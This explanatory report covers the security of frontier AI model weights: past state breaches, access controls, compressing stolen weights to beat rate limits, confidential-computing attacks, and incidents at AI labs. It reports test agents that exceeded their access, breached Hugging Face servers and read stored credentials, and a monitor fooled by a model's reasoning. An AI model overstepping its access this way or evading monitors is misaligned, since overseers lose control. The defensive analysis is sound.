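| Defence contractors | States want their designs, and copying leaves the original in place | They work under government security rules, for a customer that accepts delays |
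| Holders of cryptocurrency | A single theft can be final | They guard a short key, which they can keep offline most of the time |
| Spy agencies | Other states treat them as top-priority targets | They have vetted staff, isolated networks and nothing to sell to the public |

The cases above include three in which a state stole something very valuable from Apple, Amazon, Google, Meta or Microsoft between 2009 and 2023: Google's intellectual property, Microsoft's login code and Microsoft's signing key. Three thefts from five companies over 15 years gives a rough rate of 4% per company per year. If AI companies fared the same, and thefts at different companies were independent, four of them would have a 39% chance of at least one such theft within three years.

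Using Microsoft alone as the reference class gives two cases in 15 years, or 13% a year. Using Google after its redesign gives a rate of zero, because none of these cases count. Which cases to include is also debatable, since losing part of a company's source code is not the same kind of loss as losing a complete model. Any single base rate for AI companies therefore depends mostly on the choice of reference class.

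Defence contractors probably resemble AI companies most closely in why attackers target them, and large technology firms in how they work. Cryptocurrency exchanges are a less close match, but thefts from them are hard to hide because owners notice missing coins and the transfers appear on a public ledger. The theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, which the FBI attributed to North Korea, became public within hours. When attackers copy a design or model, the owner still has the original and may not notice. The public record of thefts is therefore less complete for defence contractors and technology firms.

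### Two ways to read the record

On a pessimistic reading, if Google, Microsoft, FireEye and the CIA couldn't keep determined intruders out, younger, fast-growing companies won't either. The attackers also come back. The group that sought login systems in 2009 may be the one that used Microsoft's key 14 years later, and the Russian service reached Microsoft twice in about three years.

But a list of famous breaches leaves out the organisations that the same attackers tried and failed to enter, and nobody knows how many there are. Amazon's cloud division, for instance, said that it did not use Orion and that the spies had not compromised its services, as The CyberWire reported. Companies that were not breached rarely become case studies. RAND's list of attack vectors has a similar limit because it consists mostly of methods that have worked. It shows what can happen but not how often attempts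 fail.

The five cases are also less varied than they look. Microsoft was a victim in three of them, and two hacking groups may have carried out four. Any conclusion that large companies in general can't defend themselves would depend heavily on evidence about one company's old login systems.

The optimistic view is that Google lost intellectual property but ended up with a much stronger system, all the companies here survived, and many other valuable secrets have, as far as anyone knows, stayed secret. The board's comparison of cloud providers supports this view, since it found that several firms had adopted better controls without first losing a key.

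These estimates count only known thefts, and others may never have become public. Of the companies hit in the 2009 attack on Google and others, only Google both confirmed it was a victim and publicly blamed China. Graham Cluley's *Google, China, Censorship and Hacking* called the admission "highly unusual". TechRadar's *The inside story of the infamous SolarWinds hack* reports that the chief executive of SolarWinds has said companies often fix problems without telling anyone, partly because others shame the victims. If the public hears of only one such theft in three, the 4% above becomes 12%, and the 39% becomes 78%. Victims may not know about a theft either. In three of the five cases, the organisation that lost the secret learned of it from a customer or the press.

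A company can also escape harm when its defences fail. Thousands of SolarWinds customers installed the backdoor but came to no harm because the spies weren't interested in them. Storm-0558 could have opened almost any mailbox on Exchange Online but chose a few hundred. An AI company with no known breach may have good security, or it may have been spared because no state has yet made it a priority. In the second case, it will lose that protection as its models become more valuable.

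How well a company can recover also depends on what was stolen. Microsoft could cancel a stolen key, which ended the group's access almost at once. Google could not get its intellectual property back, and an AI company could not recall a stolen model. The security improvements that followed these breaches protect future secrets, but they help little if the most important one has already been stolen.

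### Nevo's argument, and the case for doing the basics

Sella Nevo uses past breaches to argue that AI companies need defences designed against state attackers. He told Rodriguez and Harris that even Iran's secret nuclear programme and most American national security agencies had failed to keep intruders out. He explains that a modern computer system has millions of components, nearly all unknown to its owner, and that a flaw in any one of many of them can compromise the owner's security.

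Nevo supports his argument with more than a list of failures, which could be dismissed as selective. He also describes advantages that states have and criminals lack. Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in the country to report the software flaws they find to the government, which according to Nevo passes them to its hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the channels through which others report flaws, and so collect a steady supply of zero-days without having to find any. Victims can't remove that advantage by updating their software promptly.

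Specialists who have examined the Microsoft cases put more weight on plain mistakes. The security engineer Adam Shostack, in Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft*, called the board's findings "a well-earned rebuke". The board listed measures that would have helped, each of which at least one large provider already used. On this view, the record is weak evidence of whether a state can beat the best defences, because most of these targets didn't have them. The test account at Microsoft lacked a second login factor, which RAND asks for even at its lowest security level. The CIA unit's shared passwords and missing records were similar failures.

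This is encouraging for an AI company that does the basics everywhere, but it is unclear whether any large organisation manages that. Microsoft had excellent engineers and a policy that required a second factor, yet the policy had missed an account. An AI company has fewer forgotten systems because it is younger, but it adds new systems quickly and will inherit old ones if it buys other firms. Storm-0558 got into Microsoft's network in 2021 through the computer of an engineer whose employer Microsoft had just acquired.

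The "plain mistakes" account fits the SolarWinds customers less well. They had installed an official update from a supplier they had reason to trust, as security teams advise. Better routine security would not have kept the backdoor out, but cutting the affected servers off from the internet would have disabled it, because it could do nothing until it contacted its operators. A frontier developer could also disconnect the machines that hold its weights from the internet, except for those that serve customers.

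## Which security methods carry over to AI models, and which do not

Protecting a model is mostly ordinary security work. A frontier developer has laptops, passwords, networks and employees like any other company, and the measures that would have kept spies out of Microsoft's test account would work just as well there. The differences come from the model itself, which has to run constantly in many places at once, and which nobody can take back once it is stolen.

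### Ten mostly familiar controls

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten controls that protect its model weights. The August edition lists the same ten, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog rud.is. The controls belong to ASL-3, the set of protections Anthropic has used since May 2025 against most attackers, though not the most capable states.

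| Control | What it stops | Where it was common before frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on how fast data can leave | Quiet copying of a very large file | Classified networks restrict outgoing data, but a speed limit based on the size of one file is unusual |
| A second employee's approval for access to weights | One rogue employee, or an intruder with one employee's login | Large bank transfers, nuclear weapons |
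| Lists of approved software for staff computers | Malware, however it arrives | Cash machines, some government departments |
| Hardware security keys | Fake login pages that collect passwords | Google and other large technology firms |
| Logins only from approved devices | An intruder who logs in from another computer | Companies that manage their staff's laptops |
| Restrictions on cloud storage | Copies of the weights in places the company doesn't watch | Firms that have to keep customer data in one country |
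| Hourly logins for powerful accounts | Long use of a stolen login | Online banking |
| Separate network zones | Moving from a minor system to an important one | Card payment systems |
| Central monitoring | Intrusions that show up only across several systems' records | Banks and most large companies |
| Rejection of sensitive requests from unknown networks | Use of a stolen login from the thief's own computers | Companies whose administrators can work only from the office network |

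The controls work best in combination. If an attacker lures an engineer to a fake login page, the attacker gets nothing useful, because the engineer's hardware key works only with the real site's address. If the attacker instead copies the digital token that keeps the engineer logged in, the token won't work from an unknown network, and it expires within an hour if it belongs to a powerful account. An attacker who works from inside the engineer's own laptop gets around both obstacles but still can't open the weights alone, because the request requires a stated reason, confirmation with a physical key, and a colleague's approval.

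Each control also has limits. A list of approved software would not have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, because it came in an official update that customers would have approved. Requiring a second employee's approval can fail if the two collude, and a busy employee may approve requests without reading them. Exceptions can also undo a good rule. In May 2025 Anthropic wrote that it was still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls. In August 2026 it redacted caveats on six of the ten, and rud.is points out that readers can't tell which six.

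Anthropic regards most of this as established practice. In 2025 it described four of the main controls among the more than 100 it had added for ASL-3, and called only the limits on outgoing data "more unique, experimental". The rest of its programme draws on general standards, such as NIST 800-53, a catalogue of controls that US federal agencies use. Using established methods is an advantage because thousands of organisations have already found out where they fail, and a company can hire people who know them and auditors who can check them. RAND also thought that existing frameworks lay strong foundations, but warned that companies need to apply a broad set of practices comprehensively to avoid significant gaps.

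### Weights compared with a signing key

Security engineers are very good at guarding small secrets. Like an AI model, a signing key such as the one Microsoft lost is just numbers, and a copy is as good as the original. But most methods for protecting a key depend on features that a model doesn't have.

A signing key never has to leave its hardware security module, a sealed device of the kind that banks use. A small processor inside the device can do all the signing, because a modern key may be only 32 bytes long. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, more than 60 billion times as much.

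The weights also have to be in the memory of the chips that produce the model's answers. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one copy of this model would fill 25 of them. Serving millions of users takes many copies on thousands of chips, often in several countries, and each chip has to hold at least part of the secret weights in usable form.

AI researchers need to look inside a model for their work, while nobody needs to look inside a signing key. Researchers retrain the model, compare altered versions, and study its internal workings to find out whether it is safe. Training also leaves behind many intermediate copies, some of which are worth stealing. A competitor can use distillation to copy some of a model's ability from a million of its answers, whereas checking a million signatures does not reveal the key.

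Models differ most from keys after a theft, because a company cannot cancel a stolen model as it can a stolen key. A thief also has to present a stolen key to the victim's systems, where good login records may reveal the misuse. A stolen model can run in private for years without contacting its developer.

The closest equivalent to a sealed device for weights is still a proposal. Gekker and colleagues describe a "secure weight module", hardware that would store the weights and do all the computing on them inside a tamper-resistant boundary. It would have no operating system and accept only a few commands. That simplicity might let engineers prove mathematically that it works as intended. Such a proof is probably impractical for an ordinary chip with billions of transistors. The module's designers would still have to limit how much the model's answers reveal about the weights.

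### How long copying takes

The 2 terabytes in this example are 16 trillion bits. A thief could copy them in about 4.4 hours over a good office connection, which carries 1 gigabit per second. If the company limits outgoing data to 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about 18.5 days.

How much the delay helps depends on how likely the company is to notice the theft. If the company has a chance *p* of detecting it on any given day, and copying takes *T* days, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 5%, the thief has a 99% chance of finishing the 4.4-hour copy undetected, but only a 39% chance of finishing the 18.5-day copy undetected.

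Such a limit is easy to set for a machine that only stores weights, but harder for one that serves customers, because it has to send out answers. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) models an average user as receiving ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. For 100 million users, that adds up to 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the whole model in the example above. A limit on the entire service would therefore have to be high enough to let out a full copy of the weights every day. The company can set much lower limits on individual servers and check that their output looks like normal answers. Images and video make this harder because they need far more data than text. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the systems that produce them physically separate from the servers that hold the language model.

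### What compression does to this defence

In January 2026, Brown and colleagues reported that a thief could compress a model's file before stealing it, and by much more than companies normally do. Companies compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the compressed model to work immediately, which limits the compression to about fourfold. A thief can accept a model that doesn't work well at first and repair it later with further training, which costs far less than training a new one.

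Brown and colleagues' best evidence comes from a small open model with 1.5 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would get about 25%, the original model scored 56.5% and the compressed and repaired version 54.9%. They describe the compression as sixteenfold, but by their figures the model went from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, which is about fourteenfold.

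At 10 megabits per second, sixteenfold compression would cut the 18.5 days to about 28 hours. With the same 5% daily chance of detection, the thief's chance of success would rise from 39% to 94%. To restore the original delay, the company would have to lower its limit to about 0.6 megabits per second.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. A model with seven billion parameters scored 70.5% on the same test before compression, 65.5% after fivefold compression, and 48.5% after roughly tenfold compression. It received much less repair training than the smaller model, which may explain the difference. Brown and colleagues also suggest that compression of 100-fold or more may be possible, because compressing a 70-billion-parameter model 160-fold changed its weights very little. But they did not fully test what that model could still do. Their calculation of a thief's chances also leaves out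 the computation that compression requires, which the defender might notice. It would be unwise to assume that a frontier model can be compressed 100-fold or to rule out tenfold compression.

Brown and colleagues tried three defences. One was extra training to make the weights harder to compress, but it increased their compressed size by only 3 to 10%. Another was to change the weights at regular intervals, without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days would not fit together. A thief could easily undo these changes for a single layer, but recovering a whole model proved much harder.

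As a defence, they recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second. The mark survived ordinary further training, but they did not test it against someone trying to remove it. A watermark can't prevent theft, but it could help a company find out which data centre leaked. It is useful only if the stolen copy turns up, which may never happen if a government runs the model on its own secret computers.

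### Confidential computing on AI chips

Chip makers use confidential computing, one of the SL4 controls, to give ordinary AI servers some of the qualities of a sealed device. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this works on Blackwell chips. The server's main processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the host machine's operating system never has. The links between that processor and the AI chips, and among the AI chips in the same machine, are also encrypted.

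Before any secret enters the machine, the hardware produces a signed report on itself and the software it is running, a step called attestation. A developer can store its weights in encrypted form and release the key only to machines whose reports pass verification. An intruder who takes over the host's operating system, or an administrator at the cloud provider, would then see only encrypted data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives the security of model weights as one of two main reasons to adopt these tools.

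The technology has improved much since RAND judged it unready in 2024. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the previous generation of NVIDIA chips could protect a single chip, or several if one customer took the whole group. Newer ones can protect groups of up to eight while other customers use the rest of the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown from this protection at under 7% for a model with eight billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion, though tasks that move a lot of data between processors slow down more.

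Protection for training is less developed than protection for running finished models. Gekker and colleagues note that most current work concerns running finished models, although training involves equally sensitive data and unfinished copies of the weights. They also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and systems in everyday use. Engineers still need ways to manage keys on a large scale and to investigate a break-in on a machine whose memory they aren't allowed to read.

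The protection also has weaknesses, and some are hard to fix. Researchers from IBM and Ohio State University examined NVIDIA's H100 chip in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026). They explain that code and data have to be readable inside the AI chip's own memory while the chip works on them, so the protection depends on keeping outsiders away from that memory. It also depends on the main processor, and other researchers have found a series of flaws in the protections that Intel and AMD build into theirs. Much of NVIDIA's design is secret, so Gu and colleagues had to work out parts of it by watching how the components communicate. A developer that relies on this technology has to trust a complicated product that few outsiders can inspect.

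Physical access is the most serious problem. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the latest protections from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reported that it uses a device placed between the processor and its memory, and can extract the keys that sign attestation reports. With those keys, an attacker could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one, and a developer's system might then send it the weights. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) called the attack cheap and simple, although the attacker also has to take over the core of the operating system. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the flaw.

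Attackers may be able to exploit flaws in AI chips even without physical access. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes an attack on graphics memory that can give the attacker control of the whole computer. Suppliers of confidential computing are fairly open about its limits. For example, the AI company Cohere warns customers on its *Security Model* page that attacks through timing and deep physical access remain possible.

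Confidential computing offers good protection against a remote criminal who has taken over a server, and against an ordinary employee of the cloud provider who has no physical access to the hardware. It offers much less against a state that can get a technician into the data centre. Protection against that threat still depends mostly on guards, cameras and staff checks.

### Isolated networks and the speed of research

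A company can go further and cut the weights off from outside networks altogether. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that this may eventually be necessary, and that its limits on outgoing data are a step in that direction. Armies and spy agencies have used isolated networks for decades, so the method is well understood, but it is difficult to do AI research on one.

A researcher can install a new software library in a minute on a connected network, but on an isolated one somebody has to inspect the library and carry it in, then do the same for every update. Results also have to come out, and researchers will have to wait if the company checks every chart, log and piece of code that leaves. Without those checks, an insider could hide part of a model among the files.

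Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force of about 40 people working towards SL5, said in a talk that the extreme compartmentalisation usual in secret US government programmes would carry "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies (Thiergart, 2025, in *Security*). Government security clearances take too long, and many of the engineers are not American citizens. Few would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. She thought the companies should instead make their systems radically simpler, because every additional component gives an attacker another way in. She estimated the industry needed to do this within one or two years.

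The harm from slower research depends on how close the competition is. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of a rival that works at the same speed, and isolation slows the developer's research by 20%. The lead would disappear in two and a half years. Isolation may still be worthwhile, because a theft of the newest weights could wipe out much of the lead in a day. But a company notices the slower pace every week and may never experience a theft, so it may be tempted to put isolation off.

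Isolated systems also fail through simple mistakes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The models had reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured.

### More providers, more places to defend

A developer that protects one data centre very well can still lose a model from another. In February 2026, Anthropic sold its main models directly and through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and ran special versions for government users on Amazon's classified clouds. By August, rud.is reports, Anthropic was warning that attackers have more places to target as new computing capacity comes online at providers whose security is not equally mature.

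One weak provider can account for most of a developer's risk, just as one weak company can account for most of the industry's. If three established providers each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing the weights, adding a fourth with a 5% chance raises the total risk from about 3% to almost 8%.

In 2025, Anthropic listed controls that its outside partners must match, including approval by more than one person, access records and protection against insiders. A new provider can agree to these controls in a contract well before its staff can apply them well. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a developer's weights can be no safer than its computing providers, and doubts that Anthropic could withstand corporate espionage by one of them. A security executive at Anthropic replied briefly that a recent policy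 change had dealt with the concern by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers the company promises to stop. That may settle what Anthropic had promised, but it doesn't make it any harder for a dishonest executive at a cloud provider to steal a model.

Blocking other ways to get a model's capabilities can also make stealing its weights more attractive. Developers are checking customers more carefully and making distillation harder. According to rud.is, Anthropic expects that more of the people who want its models will try to steal the weights as these measures succeed.

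### Does a good record in ordinary security carry over?

Google, Microsoft and many banks have decades of experience in security, and some AI companies have hired their experts. People who doubt that this experience will be enough for advanced AI can argue from four premises:

1. Ordinary security can tolerate some break-ins, because the victim can usually limit or repair the damage.
2. Nobody can repair the theft of a model's weights.
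3. People protect other irreplaceable secrets by rarely using them or by letting very few people near them, which is impossible for a model with millions of users.
4. AI companies will face stronger attackers than most companies have had to deal with.

Security specialists outside AI already have experience trying to prevent damage that can't be repaired. A hospital can't make leaked medical records private again, and a cryptocurrency exchange often can't recover stolen coins. But hospitals and exchanges have suffered many such losses, so this experience is not very reassuring.

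Nobody can undo a theft of model weights, but the loss may be smaller than this suggests. The thief's lead lasts only until freely available models catch up, and the developer's next model is still secret. These points are fairly reassuring about competition, but only weakly so about misuse.

Other valuable secrets have also had to stay in daily use by large numbers of people. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone cost more than $50 billion. The project was so complicated, and involved so many participants, that China was able to steal many of the plans. The example suggests that AI is not a completely new problem, but it gives little reason for optimism. There is more hope in the fact that weights are very large and that chips can now keep them encrypted for more of the time, advantages that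 the owners of aircraft designs did not have.

Google and Microsoft have defended themselves against states since long before they had frontier models, and they run many of the data centres that AI companies use. Their experience is directly relevant, at least for the parts of a system they control. But it includes serious failures, even against attacks that may not have been the most determined a state could make.

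One objection to the whole argument is that most break-ins exploit ordinary lapses, like those at Microsoft and the CIA. Dan Lahav, who co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that some attack routes are "information security classics", while others may be unique to model weights. Someone stealing a model usually has to get into a company in much the same way as someone stealing a customer list. On this view, a company with a limited budget should check every account and server before spending money on new kinds of chips.

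That is probably the right order of work, and against criminals it may be most of what a company needs. It is less convincing against a state with a supply of zero-days, which can get into a network that has no obvious lapses. The outcome then depends on what the intruder can do once inside, where the special features of weights matter a great deal. Anthropic seems to accept that existing methods won't be enough. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) quotes its plan for "moonshot R&D for security" projects against the best-resourced attackers. The record of known breaches may also make ordinary lapses look more important than they are, because a careless intruder who gets in through an old account is easier to catch than a careful one who uses a flaw nobody else knows about.

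## What the known incidents at AI companies show

In the best-documented security failures at AI companies, nobody is known to have copied the weights of a closed frontier model, but people and AI agents have gained access to most of the other things these companies need to protect. How each failure was discovered matters as much as what was lost, because a company can respond only to a theft it knows about.

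### The engineer who took Google's chip secrets

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software that helps AI chips run efficiently in its data centres. According to the Justice Department's indictment in *United States of America v. Linwei Ding* (2024), he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. The files described the design of Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer.

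Google already had many of the controls that security teams recommend. It monitored file transfers, limited access to the secrets to staff who needed them, and compared where employees scanned their badges with where they logged in. Ding copied the material into a notes app and saved it as PDF files, which helped him avoid immediate detection. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office on days when Ding was in China.

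Google nearly caught Ding on its own. In early December 2023 it detected a new upload to a second personal account, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had destroyed all his copies. Later that month he downloaded the files he had uploaded earlier to his own computer. On 29 December Google learned, apparently from a tip, according to The Wire China, that he had spoken at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun 19 months before. The case became public in March 2024, when prosecutors announced his arrest (Los Angeles Times, *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets*, 2024).

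In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The espionage counts required proof that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, ruled that prosecutors had not proved this and threw those counts out. Chhabria saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked with the government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing.

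Chhabria described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. That description helped Ding in court but reflects badly on Google's defences, because a lone insider, far weaker than a state on RAND's scale, went unnoticed for 19 months at one of the world's most experienced companies in security. A better-organised thief would not have advertised a rival company on a stage in Beijing, as Ding did. Unlike the CIA unit in the earlier case, Google had kept the records that let it reconstruct the theft within days.

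### The breach that OpenAI kept private

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff at a meeting that April, but did not tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. The public found out in July 2024 from a New York Times report, which The Star also published as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

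OpenAI's executives kept the breach quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also thought the culprit was a private person, and knew of no link to another country's government. But a rival developer would most want algorithmic insights, and a forum where researchers discuss unfinished work is a good source of them. OpenAI also judged who the hacker was without consulting the agencies that track foreign hackers.

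OpenAI had a better case for silence in 2023 than it would have today, because models were much weaker. Even in mid-2024, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said her company's latest technology would probably not do great harm in someone else's hands. But the episode worried some of OpenAI's staff. Aschenbrenner wrote to the board afterwards that the company was not doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him and said his security concerns were not the reason.

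### Contractors at Anthropic

Two failures at Anthropic involved access to models without their usual safeguards. AI companies pay large numbers of outside workers to talk to models and rate the answers, and they use the ratings in training. These workers are neither customers nor employees, and Anthropic's controls for those two groups did not cover them.

In May 2025 Anthropic began to release models with filters that block help with biological weapons. For the next eleven months, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms used by a group of contractors. About 50,000 contractors had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic admits that many of the vendors' checks could not have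 stopped even fairly unsophisticated people who wanted a biological weapon.

The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no suspicious conversation reached a reviewer. If the logging had stayed on, a reviewer might have asked within weeks why the filters were flagging requests but not stopping them.

Anthropic later had one of its models read everything the workers had typed in those eleven months. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, all but 62 from Anthropic's own teams or from people whose job was to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the test conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The gap probably did little harm, but it weakens confidence in the company's knowledge of its own systems. Anthropic itself acknowledged "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".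 Its February risk report had not considered these platforms. In August, it revised the risk level for February from very low to low.

The other failure came to light in April 2026 through an outside tip. A few contractors at data-labelling firms had obtained a login key that let them use models outside their assigned work. One of these was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models at the time, running without the biological filters. The access was available for several weeks, and for about two of them it included Mythos Preview. The contractors did not get any weights or customer data, or enter the company's core networks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but relied on someone outside the company to report it. Anthropic described both failures in its risk report of 14 August.

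### Models that reached outside systems during tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, each reported that models under test had taken unauthorised actions on outside systems. Meta reported its own case in the same weeks. These cases show how quickly a company notices when an AI agent misuses its access.

OpenAI had several chances to notice what its agents were doing. In late May, one of its teams saw agents getting onto the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team opened an investigation, repaired the affected system and let the tests resume.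 OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was.

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, announcing on 16 July that an AI agent had broken in, but it did not know whose. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. The alert that made OpenAI investigate properly came on 19 July. OpenAI connected it to the breach the next day and disclosed its part on 21 July. Hugging Face had shut the agents out within two days, whereas OpenAI's alert came 54 days after the agents first accessed the internet without authorisation, on 26 May.

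By then the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A human spy with those credentials might have tried to interfere with the monitoring.

Anthropic began looking for incidents only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, in a review that covered 141,006 test runs. In a letter to the company's chief executive, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, noted that by Anthropic's own account the earliest case happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. He wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that the company had not answered his question about whether anyone there, or at the security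 testing firm Irregular, had noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

The three months turned out to be an underestimate. In August, while collecting material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found records that the first search had missed (Anthropic, 2026). They contained a fourth case, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as in July. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million of them for a Claude model to examine. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

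Casar's criticism is largely fair. Anthropic had the evidence all along but examined only a sample of these records, and it missed a case on its first attempt even when it knew what to look for. The larger search is fairly good evidence that those records contain no more similar cases, although it relied on an AI model to judge what the first pass had found.

Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three cases it had studied in depth. The monitors that block actions before they happen reliably caught them. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most worrying case. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not, and the monitor accepted that reasoning. Companies that use AI to monitor AI therefore need some checks that don't rely on the monitored model's reasoning, such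 as records of network traffic.

The UK institute's case differed because the institute had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. The institute reported the incident on 4 August.

### What Anthropic changed

On 31 August Anthropic announced changes and admitted that its tests had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. If a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, a new monitor blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its most dangerous internal tests to stronger isolation.

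Outside testers now have to follow similar rules. They must run tests offline unless a test needs the internet, and check before each run that there is no connection. They must also have the model look for ways out of the test environment under close supervision, make sure that the task can be solved, and watch the model's actions as they happen. Instructions must tell the model "You should not access the internet". Earlier instructions had falsely said that it had no access, which gave the models a reason to doubt that what they saw was real.

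The announcement also described a wider security campaign that had begun in April, before anyone knew of the incidents. Anthropic cut the number of people and programs with permanent access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. These measures probably do more to prevent theft than the new rules for tests. The campaign also shows that a company can put security first, at least for a few months. But Anthropic said the campaign had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside firms.

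OpenAI introduced monitoring that alerts its staff within 30 minutes and pauses the activity automatically if they have not resolved the alert by then. Under that rule, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue would at least have required someone to resolve the alert quickly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards nonprofit, welcomed the pauses at both companies but said that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

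### Distillation on an industrial scale

A company can copy a model's abilities without breaking in, by training its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called distillation. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that six Chinese companies had been extracting the abilities of American models since 2024. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. They had collected billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. The targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop reported that the agencies considered distillation the core of these companies' strategy for developing AI.

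The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The daily average was over 1.6 million, and the peak was nearly 3 million, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. The operators particularly wanted Claude's written reasoning, and used it to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. Anthropic also counted 23 million exchanges by Moonshot in the same three months and 12 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July.

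Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in the accusation. Five of the seven Chinese developers it names are also on the agencies' list, but the agencies may have relied partly on what American companies told them.

Protecting a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, even at SL5, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. All ten controls that Anthropic lists for its weights protect a file or the people and computers that can reach it. Limits on outgoing data don't help either, because the company sends the answers out on purpose.

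Anthropic's defences resemble those against credit card fraud. It looks for groups of accounts that behave alike, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself. Each measure works for a while. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba's operators quickly moved their traffic to another pool. Another developer tried more than 12,000 different requests to find ones that would reveal Claude's reasoning, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

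Better protection at one company can also shift copying attempts to others. Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, tried to copy the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best publicly available model. It gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

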